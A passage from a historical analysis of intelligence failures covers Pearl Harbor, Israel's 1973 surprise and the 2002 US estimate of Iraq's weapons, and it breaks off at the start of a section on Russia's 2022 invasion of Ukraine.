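Both commanders swore that full information would have changed what they did. The committee doubted this, given how little the two men had done with the warnings they already had, and placed the main responsibility on them. It also faulted Washington for sending out facts without explaining them. Stark's staff assumed that Kimmel would understand what the code burning meant. One more sentence explaining it would have removed any doubt about its meaning without endangering any source.

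### Too much noise, or too few signals?

The classic explanation of the surprise comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), written at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. She argued that the United States had relevant information, but every sign we now connect with Hawaii arrived among others, just as believable at the time, that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and some that even suggested the Panama Canal. Earlier false alarms made each new one less frightening. Different agencies held different pieces of the information, bureaucratic routine delayed some of them, and secrecy kept others from the people who could have used them.

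On this view, the signs look obvious only because we know what happened. A historian who starts from the bombing notices the grid of the harbour and overlooks the questions about Manila and San Diego. Analysts at the time used their expectations to decide which messages deserved attention, and they expected a move south. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling called the danger "a poverty of expectations". Wohlstetter concluded that better organization would help, but that ambiguity would remain and states should prepare to survive surprises they fail to predict.

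The expectation that Japan would move south was also correct, since it invaded Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. In *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating*, Ford imagines the joint estimate that American intelligence might have written on 4 December 1941, though no such estimates existed then. He begins it by predicting, with considerable confidence, that Japan will very soon attack British and Dutch targets in Southeast Asia. This would have been good analysis, but it would not have helped put Hawaii on alert.

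Ariel Levite, a political scientist, and David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, think Wohlstetter misdiagnosed the failure. They argue that the decisive information was never collected, so analysts had too few signals to find, however much noise there was. Kahn stresses that no message the Americans had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Levite contrasts the case with the battle of Midway six months later, when better codebreaking let the Americans ambush a Japanese fleet. Dahl reaches a similar conclusion in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He compares failures with successes and finds that precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it matter more than imagination or better analysis.

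The list of signs mostly supports Levite and Kahn. The war warning, the code burning and the one o'clock instruction were signs of war but did not identify Hawaii as a target, while the grid concerned Hawaii but did not show that an attack was coming. Only the submarine and the radar contact indicated an attack on Hawaii, and they came within the last ninety minutes. Wohlstetter's account fits those two well, since officers had both reports and explained them away. It also explains why nobody asked harder questions about the missing carriers. But even without the noise, the evidence available a week earlier would have made a strong case for war and only a modest one for an attack on Pearl Harbor.

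The United States had collected some of the relevant evidence but lacked the people to read it in time. On 2 December Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate whether the warships in port had anti-torpedo nets, and on 6 December the consulate replied that it thought the battleships did not. Americans intercepted both messages but translated them only after the attack. Unread naval traffic also showed that in late October and early November the Japanese carriers had arranged to practise firing torpedoes at anchored capital ships, and that they had drilled in refuelling at sea and prepared to carry extra oil on deck.

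Sources disagree about how much Japanese deception contributed to the failure. Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, attributes the surprise largely to a plan of radio silence and false transmissions, which made the Japanese fleet appear to be waiting at home for the Americans, as it had rehearsed for decades. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* instead blames the shortage of codebreakers. The two explanations partly depend on each other, because false radio traffic works best on listeners who can hear a transmitter but cannot read its messages.

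Reading the naval messages would still have left some uncertainty. Parker prints 72 of them, which someone who knew about the attack selected from more than 26,000. Perhaps the clearest clue pointing to Hawaii is a weather report sent to the strike force on 30 November, which gives the wind at "AI". That meant Oahu, but Parker dates the identification to about 1942 in a note.

The two accounts imply different gains for an analyst able to read everything at once. If Wohlstetter is right, such an analyst would benefit from seeing the grid, the code burning and the missing carriers together, but would also see every rumour about Siberia and would still rank Southeast Asia first. If Levite and Kahn are right, reading MAGIC faster would have added little, because the target was not in it. The large gain would have come from reading the naval traffic, but someone would first have had to break the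 code, which in 1941 was largely a matter of labour. An analyst with those messages could have worked out that Japan's carriers were preparing to sail a long way and torpedo large warships at anchor, which they could do in only a few Pacific harbours.

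## The Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, October 1973

At about 2 p.m. on Saturday, 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights. Israel had held the Golan and the Sinai peninsula, east of the canal, since the Six-Day War of 1967. The attack came on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most of Israel's soldiers were reservists who were still at home. Israel won with substantial American help after 19 days of fighting, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

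Israeli analysts in 1973 were much better informed than American analysts in 1941, who had read no message that mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Israelis had a spy close to the Egyptian president, and they could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies gathering at the front.

Israel also depended on warning more than most countries because it needed time to call up its reserves. Military Intelligence, a branch of the army's general staff, was the only body that wrote national estimates. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ran spies abroad but had no formal responsibility for analysis.

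### The Concept

Military Intelligence worked from a theory that Israelis came to call "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, the theory was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Egypt had not acquired that air power, so the theory implied that neither country would attack.

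The first part came from excellent sources. In 1970 Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, offered to spy for Israel. Nasser died that September, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, made Marwan a close adviser. An essay published by ICGS, an Israeli research institute, describes what Marwan then gave the Mossad, including minutes of Egyptian meetings with Soviet leaders. These showed that Egypt did not think it could fight without long-range Soviet fighters to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to threaten Israeli cities. The anonymous essayist, who worked in Military Intelligence's research department at the time, thinks Marwan was deceiving Israel but accepts that the documents were authentic.

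The theory had also made correct predictions. In late 1972 the Mossad reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the new head of Military Intelligence, General Eli Zeira, told ministers that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure and said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat drew back, and there was no fighting along the canal.

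By then, Sadat had dropped the condition on which the theory depended. During 1972 he decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. According to a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, he knew that his army could not retake all of Sinai, but it could seize a strip along the canal's eastern bank while anti-aircraft missiles on the western bank protected it. An army that stayed within range of those missiles had much less need to destroy Israeli air bases. Kipnis (2023) describes Sadat opening a secret channel to Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, in February 1973, while preparing a limited war to force negotiations if his peace initiative failed.

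Israeli analysts were still watching for the aircraft. The lack of deliveries could mean that Egypt was not ready or that it no longer thought it needed the planes, and the delivery records could not show which. To notice that Egypt's thinking had changed, the analysts had to ask whether Sadat still wanted the kind of war he had once requested the planes for.

Participants disagree about whether Israel had been told of the new strategy. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said that he had passed on information about it, which Zeira denied. Zamir had at least raised the idea at the December 1972 meeting, where he said that Sadat's army would not fight big campaigns but might fight "a small war". Even so, he expected local incidents, not an attack along the whole canal.

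Military Intelligence may have left some of the contrary evidence out of its files. After the war Yoel Ben-Porat, who had commanded its communications-intercept unit, searched for reports that contradicted the Concept. He told the former intelligence officer Shmuel Bar that analysts had judged most of them unreliable and therefore had not filed them. Bar recounts the conversation in a note to *7 October* (2024). Rejecting one weak report may be sensible, but an analyst who later consulted the files would have found little evidence against the Concept, and so had more reason to reject the next contrary report.

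### The May 1973 alert

In the spring of 1973 new reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and General David Elazar, the chief of staff, began preparing the army for war under the code name Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, saying that the Arabs knew they were not ready and would not fight. No attack came, and the preparations were costly, although accounts differ on how many reservists the army called up.

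Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, according to the Times of Israel's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025). After that, neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged his analysis.

Zeira had been right that Egypt would not attack in May, but for the wrong reason. Sadat had intended to attack then, but his ally, the Syrian president Hafez al-Assad, asked him to wait. The Soviet Union had promised Assad tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, and the Syrian army needed a few months to bring them into service.

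The quiet in May was therefore weak evidence for the Concept. Israelis should have expected it whether Egypt was unready, Sadat had postponed the attack, or Israel's own preparations had deterred him. They could not have known about Assad's request, but they could have asked why the Egyptian army stood down before deciding who had been right. Instead, the alert made two sceptics of the Concept more cautious about spending money on the next warning. Cancelled attacks had similarly strengthened Stalin's doubts in 1941. The number of false alarms a state should accept depends on the harm from missing an attack, which for Israel could be disastrous.

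### The last ten days

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad building near Tel Aviv and warned Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Israel had already received 11 war warnings from foreign intelligence sources that month. The day before Hussein's visit, according to a quotation in the ICGS essay, Zamir had told the general staff that the Mossad did not expect war soon.

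Egypt announced a military exercise along the canal for 1 to 7 October. Every night, large convoys arrived behind the sand ramparts on the Egyptian side, and the noise of tractors kept Israeli soldiers awake. Egypt had held similar exercises before, so Israeli Military Intelligence attributed the activity to the exercise. It interpreted the Syrian build-up separately, as a defensive deployment prompted by fear of an Israeli attack.

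Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but together they required two unrelated events in the same week: an unusually large Egyptian exercise and an unusually large Syrian precaution. A joint attack would explain both. The Agranat Commission found that the deployments were unprecedented in size and in how they faced the front lines. Smaller oddities included reports that Egyptian soldiers had permission to eat during the Ramadan fast.

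On the night of 4–5 October, Israel intercepted messages showing that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from Syria. Neither an exercise nor a defensive deployment explained the evacuation. According to minutes described by Israel National News, Zeira told the general staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria. He later testified that the evacuation had troubled him. The commission found that Military Intelligence began to lose confidence on 5 October, but the directorate still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low".

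On 5 October Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*), but he did not get the reserves called up.

One reason for calm was a set of secret listening devices, which Israelis called the "special means". Many details are still classified, but they were apparently battery-powered instruments planted inside Egypt to eavesdrop on sensitive communications. In 1972 Ben-Porat had assured Meir that they would give warning of an Egyptian attack. Zeira told the commission that they were his insurance, because they would show if his analysts were wrong.

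But Zeira had the devices switched on for only a few hours, several days before the war. Historians and former officers say that he refused to use them earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to put them at risk. Zeira disputed this. Israel's leaders believed that the devices were on, so they took his reports of nothing unusual as further support for the Concept, even though devices that are switched off pick up nothing whether or not an attack is coming. Zeira's reasoning was also circular, because he relied on the devices to correct the Concept but used the Concept to decide whether to switch them on.

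The last warning came from Marwan, who sent the Mossad a vague message late on 4 October asking for an urgent meeting about war. Zamir flew to London and met him just before midnight on the 5th. A call about the meeting woke Meir at 3:50 a.m. on the 6th. The full telegram, which the Israel State Archives have translated in *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, reported that Egypt and Syria would attack that day "towards evening". Marwan put the chance at 99%, because Sadat might still change his mind.

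Israeli commanders expected the attack at 6 p.m. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Elazar wanted that morning to mobilize widely and strike the Syrian air force first, while Dayan wanted only a partial mobilization and opposed the strike. Meir sided with Elazar on mobilization but refused to attack first, because she expected to need American help and did not want the world to blame Israel for the war. Ministers were still arguing when the sirens sounded at 2 p.m. The attack came four hours earlier than expected, which further disrupted the call-up and caught the tanks near the canal before they were in their planned defensive positions.

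### Was Marwan working for Egypt?

Several people with inside knowledge believe Marwan was a double agent. The strongest evidence is the information he did not pass on. The ICGS essayist argues that Marwan must have known of the change in Egypt's war plan in 1972 but did not report it. In mid-September 1973, Marwan said the attack would come at the end of the year. He then sent nothing until 4 October, although Sadat told his National Security Council on 29 September that he would soon go to war. Marwan also refused to carry a communications device and never took a polygraph test.

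In 2025 the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation that reached the same conclusion. According to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, the investigation found that Marwan had attended meetings from late August at which Sadat and Assad set the date. It also quoted posthumously released remarks by Shlomo Gazit, Zeira's successor, who called Marwan the central cog in Egypt's deception plan. Bregman, who had publicly exposed Marwan as a spy, takes a similar view in *Double talk in the Yom Kippur War*.

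The Mossad called the investigation baseless. *A Question of Loyalty*, by Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist who has studied the 1973 failure for decades, examines the main arguments that Marwan was a double agent and finds them groundless. Egyptian opinion is also divided. Many Egyptian commentators celebrated the 2025 report, but the Egyptian news site Masrawy reported in December 2026 that Mohamed Rashad, a former senior Egyptian intelligence officer, had denied that Marwan misled Israel about the date, citing Zamir's telegram to Meir as evidence.

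Some of the suspicious facts have innocent explanations. Sadat's postponements could account for the wrong dates, as Hitler's could in 1941. The warning is hard to reconcile with Egypt controlling Marwan. The essayist thinks it came too late to stop the crossing and served to protect Marwan's reputation. But it started the mobilization and led Elazar to ask for a pre-emptive strike, which Egypt could not have known Meir would refuse. Egypt would have been putting its whole plan at great risk to preserve one agent's credibility.

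The people making these claims also have reputations to protect. If Marwan was a planted agent, some of the blame would shift from Military Intelligence to the Mossad, which recruited him. An arbitrator found in 2007 that Zeira had leaked Marwan's name to journalists, a case Bar-Joseph describes in *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold*. The Mossad defended Marwan in its own 2023 book, which Israeli observers dismissed as self-praise, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War*.

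On the present evidence, Marwan was more likely a real spy who reported selectively or late than a double agent. In either case, Israel's leaders relied on him too much. Gazit thought they had not accepted that war was imminent until Marwan explicitly said so, even though they could see the tanks.

### The Agranat Commission

The commission, chaired by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first findings in April 1974. It placed the main responsibility for the mistaken estimates on Zeira and his head of research, General Arie Shalev, and concluded that both should leave their posts. They had clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. The commission also found that Zeira had no grounds for promising the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The army had trusted this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies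 with regular troops alone.

The commission also recommended Elazar's dismissal. It thought he should have asked for a partial mobilization at the start of the week, when he could see that the enemy forces far outnumbered his own, and for an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Not asking for mobilization was a separate mistake from believing the estimate, since even a low probability of war could justify some precautions, as it could have for Stalin.

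The Agranat Commission cleared Dayan, reasoning that a defence minister did not have to order more than his military advisers had recommended, and it praised Meir for mobilizing on the morning of the attack. Critics thought this let the politicians off too lightly, and JTA headlined its article *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*. Moshe Ya'alon, who later headed Military Intelligence and became defence minister, argued that a policymaker who adopts an estimate shares responsibility for it (quoted in Shapira, 2025, *Early Warning Revisited*).

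### Why the estimate held

Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski explain the failure through the personalities of two senior officers, Zeira and Yona Bandman, who headed the research department's Egyptian branch. They argue that both had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. Such a person tends to adopt an early answer that fits the evidence and then stick to it, treating later information as a threat to it. Two such officers could have read every report about the canal without reconsidering whether Egypt would fight.

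The Agranat Commission found Zeira outstandingly able but noted his great self-confidence and his readiness to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. Danny Matt, a paratroop commander, said after hearing him lecture that he would have preferred a less certain intelligence chief.

The best evidence for the theory is that other intelligence officers disagreed with Zeira. Ben-Porat doubted the low estimate of the chance of war, as did the head of the research department's Syrian branch and intelligence officers in the navy and the Northern Command. Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside Military Intelligence had warned of the danger and Zeira had ignored them. The evidence therefore did not lead everyone to the same conclusion, and another chief might have given the government a different estimate.

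But observers can easily find rigidity in someone after he has been proved wrong. Zeira was just as certain in May, when colleagues admired his composure. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure rigidity beforehand, and in successes as well as failures. Shalev is also an awkward case because he testified that he had been willing to reconsider the Concept, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it.

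Israel's intelligence structure made Zeira's personality matter more. Because Military Intelligence had a monopoly on estimates, ministers did not hear the dissenting officers. Secrecy also divided the evidence, and the intelligence officer of the Northern Command, which faced Syria, did not know about Hussein's warning. A second analytical service might have offered another view, but it could easily have agreed with the first, since in late September the Mossad did not expect war soon either.

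Deception explains less of the failure. Egypt's exercise gave Israeli analysts an innocent explanation for the convoys, and the commission agreed that it had misled them. But the exercise worked largely because the Concept had already led them to expect one, and it did not account for the Soviet evacuation. The analysts had also underestimated how much Egypt would risk to erase the humiliation of 1967. The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir calls this kind of error a fundamental surprise, in which the victim discovers that it was wrong about itself, including its own strength. A situational surprise, such as being wrong about the hour of an attack, does not change how the victim sees itself.

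Zeira's personality is probably the best explanation for why he held on to the Concept during the final two days, when the evidence against it had become much harder to dismiss. It does less to explain why so many capable people had accepted the Concept until then. The Concept's good sources and record of correct predictions are probably enough to explain that.

### The reforms

The commission recommended ending Military Intelligence's monopoly and giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser. The Mossad built up its own research department, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, gained the authority to send estimates directly to political leaders. Military Intelligence drew up a list of war indicators so that warnings would depend less on analysts' guesses about the enemy's intentions.

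Gazit also created a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israelis call it the Devil's Advocate or *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the director of Military Intelligence, so a department chief cannot block an unwelcome paper.

The arrangement protects dissenters, but it also makes their dissent easier to discount. Because the unit's job is to disagree, a director learns little from its disagreement alone. The unit has to persuade with evidence or an explanation that the other analysts missed. Israeli officers still debate how much the unit has contributed, and by 2023 it had lost staff and influence.

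The lessons of 1973 created new problems. Amos Yadlin, a later head of Military Intelligence, said that analysts had become hesitant and overcautious because they feared misjudging intentions again, so they concentrated on what enemies could do. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, Military Intelligence still thought the visit might be a deception.

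## The American estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of its main conclusions were wrong. The analysts described weapons that did not exist, whereas Stalin, the American commanders in Hawaii and the Israeli general staff had each missed a real attack. European governments still remembered the mistake when Washington warned them about Ukraine in 2022.

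The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. Members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for it in September 2002, during a debate about military action, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The agencies had never before produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, devoted to Iraq's weapons.

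### The judgements and the findings

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compares the team's findings with the estimate.

| Subject | Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
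| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to restart the programme after 1991 |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, mobile factories and a larger programme than before the 1991 Gulf War | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had no mobile factories |
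| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit of 150 km | High | Correct |

The declassified summary of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) records that three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, still wanted nuclear weapons, but saw no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought he had, but disputed the main piece of evidence. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading germs or chemicals. No agency suggested that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and stopped making them.

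### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, which can make bomb fuel by spinning uranium gas very fast to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common one. The Department of Energy disputed this evidence. The alternative was that Iraq wanted the tubes as bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

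The tubes fitted the rocket exactly. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in its rockets, and its rocket tubes from that time had the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The new tubes were much less suitable for centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built with them to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

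The Army's centre for conventional weapons judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made CIA analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The CIA was therefore relying on the Army's mistake, even though the two agencies appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently.

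The CIA also passed up a chance to find the mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications for comparison. The agency rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Analysts who accepted the centrifuge theory then found support for it in facts that also fitted the rocket explanation. They thought the price of up to $17.50 a tube was suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise version. Iraq's use of intermediaries also made them suspicious, but Jervis points out that Iraq used front companies for legitimate goods too, and that UN sanctions banned buying the tubes even for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

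Iraq was demanding more precision than a simple rocket seemed to need, which did count against the rocket theory. The Iraq Survey Group eventually found that the rockets were inaccurate and the official in charge wanted quick results, so frightened engineers tightened the specifications instead of working out what was wrong.

The analysts' error about the tubes was avoidable. They did not need to know Saddam's intentions to see that the tubes matched a rocket he already had. The CIA's director, George Tenet, who was also responsible for coordinating the other agencies, did not know about the dispute over the tubes until the agencies were drafting the estimate.

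### Curveball

The judgement about biological weapons depended mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who was seeking asylum in Germany. He said that Iraq had built germ factories on vehicles to evade inspectors, and that he had been present when an accident at one killed 12 people in 1998. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of him, American analysts, who had said in the late 1990s that Iraq could have biological weapons, now said that it did.

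Nobody on the American side had properly checked the source known as Curveball. German intelligence questioned him, refused to let the Americans do the same, and passed on summaries. The Pentagon's collectors saw their job as only to pass the reports on, and left it to analysts to decide whether they were credible. The analysts found them credible partly because they fitted what they already believed about Iraq, then used them to support those beliefs, which Jervis notes was circular. Jervis also raises the possibility that the story fitted so well because Curveball had researched it on the internet.

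There were several signs that the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball was unreliable. The one American who met him before the war, in May 2000, found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said Iraq's mobile biological weapons trucks used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

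The estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to several sources, who were Curveball and three others with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and by July analysts were using it again. Another took back his story after the war. Analysts had also confirmed the locations of some of the buildings Curveball described, but in December 2002 a CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been there.

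Similarly, a foreign service sent the CIA three reports about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and the CIA eventually concluded that they all rested on the same forged documents. Most agencies had given the story little weight, but the Department of Energy used it to argue that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme even if the tubes were for rockets.

Curveball's false claims about biological weapons also made analysts more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones. Jervis defends this kind of inference in principle, since a state that is secretly making one banned weapon is more likely to be making another. But in this case, a single false source raised confidence in two judgements that seemed to support each other.

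The rest of the chemical case came mainly from satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts saw more of them from March 2002 and concluded that Iraq had resumed production. But the United States also began photographing many more sites that month, so analysts may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures. The trucks could also have been there to supply water or fight fires.

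On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. CIA officers had been arguing about Curveball for weeks, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later.

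### Jervis's defence of the conclusion

Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that careful analysts could still have reached the wrong answer, a point he first made in a 2006 article. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran, hidden earlier programmes and obstructed inspectors for years, and he had the money and scientists to start again. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that he had active programmes. Jervis thinks the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit, but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

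According to Jervis, a sound estimate would have said that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile, but that this conclusion came mostly from Iraq's past behaviour, with little direct evidence. The analysts did not realize how much they were relying on plausibility. Powell, for example, quoted intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. Jervis remarks that the same orders from Canada would have led to a very different conclusion.

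No one tested the possibility that Iraq had disarmed. Analysts could have asked what else they would see if the programmes were real, such as purchases of other centrifuge parts or safety equipment around the mobile factories. They had no evidence of either. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes before he defected in 1995, told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis cannot explain why analysts paid so little attention to his account.

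American analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A CIA memo argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile factories were well hidden. If Iraq was good at hiding things, a failed search was only weak evidence that the factories didn't exist. But it could not be evidence that they did, because inspectors were at least as likely to find nothing if there were no factories.

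Jervis argues persuasively that suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, but less so that better analysis would mainly have made the estimate less certain. Without the tubes, Curveball and the trucks, the agencies would have been left with roughly what they had said in the late 1990s, that Iraq might have kept some old weapons and could make more, but that there was no firm evidence it was doing so. That conclusion is different from the estimate's, and the State Department's bureau came close to it on nuclear weapons. Jervis accepts that the estimate would have been much less alarming without Curveball and one influential CIA analyst who championed the centrifuge theory. Even so, a careful analyst could not have concluded that Iraq had disarmed.

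### Why Saddam acted as if he had something to hide

After the 1991 war, the UN made lifting economic sanctions conditional on Iraq's disarmament. Saddam first tried to keep some of his weapons hidden. When inspections proved more intrusive than he expected, he ordered Hussein Kamel to destroy them in secret. Iraq kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not later prove that it had happened.

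Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to think that he might still have the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he obstructed inspectors partly because a thorough inspection would have exposed his weakness. He also feared that the Americans would use inspections to find and kill him. Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of how he would react.

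Very few Iraqis knew the truth. Senior officers told investigators that they had believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. An American spy among them might have confirmed the estimate in good faith.

Saddam's policy made little sense even given his own aims, since an American invasion was a much greater danger to him than Iran. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed this account before the war.

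### Did politics shape the estimate?

President George W. Bush's administration wanted to remove Saddam, so many people suspected that analysts had told it what it wanted to hear. The Senate committee in 2004 and the WMD Commission in 2005 both found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. However, analysts may not have wanted to admit to giving in. A Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr, who had led an internal CIA review, that the committee could not find anyone who had felt pushed. Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

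Jervis's comparisons are better evidence. The CIA adopted its view of the tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure for war. Foreign services with no reason to please Bush also thought Iraq had weapons programmes. The American agencies refused to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, even when the administration pressed them to.

Paul Pillar, who oversaw Middle East estimates at the time, blames political leaders more than the agencies. According to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he points out that the estimate undercut the case for war, because analysts judged Saddam unlikely to use his weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless the Americans invaded. But Pillar has also said that analysts were influenced more subtly by knowing which conclusions the administration would welcome. In FPRI's *Fixing the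 Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner treats Iraq as a breakdown in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. He has argued elsewhere that leaders are most tempted to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need help selling it.

There is some evidence of this subtler influence. A Department of Energy analyst told the WMD Commission that the department had faced no political pressure, but that it had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The published version of the estimate was also worded more confidently than the secret one. The secret text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published the same month, simply states that Iraq has continued them.

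The most telling sign may be that the agencies did not reassess their conclusions after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. The inspectors found no trace of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and saw the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking hard at the evidence once they understood that war was coming. Politics therefore explains little about why they first believed that Iraq had the weapons, but it probably helps explain why they expressed so few doubts and did not check again.

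### The lesson of 1991

The agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq a decade earlier. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large hidden programme that had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to making more than 30,000.

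By 2002, analysts were worried about another surprise like the one in 1991. They had learned, correctly, that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and that a failed search did not prove it had none. But the WMD Commission found that they began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had added to the pressure by criticizing the agencies for assuming that other countries could not adapt equipment bought for another purpose. Jervis thinks this criticism made analysts more willing to believe that Iraq would turn the tubes into centrifuges.

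Israeli Military Intelligence reacted similarly to its failure in 1973, later suspecting that Sadat's peace visit was a trick. The Americans needed better information to avoid both misses and false alarms in Iraq. They had relied heavily on UN inspectors and did not develop adequate sources to replace them after the inspectors left in 1998.

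## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022. It had taken Crimea in 2014 and had backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas since then, but this time it tried to capture Kyiv, the capital, and replace the government. American and British intelligence had warned allies of such an attack since the autumn, and those allies still remembered the American and British mistake about Iraq. The French and German governments and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought a full-scale invasion was unlikely.

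The earlier cases offer few chances to compare intelligence services. In 2022, several capable services assessed the same event at the same time, from partly overlapping evidence, and disagreed. They had to judge whether Russia would attack, on what scale, and how the war would go, and none of the governments in the table got all three right.

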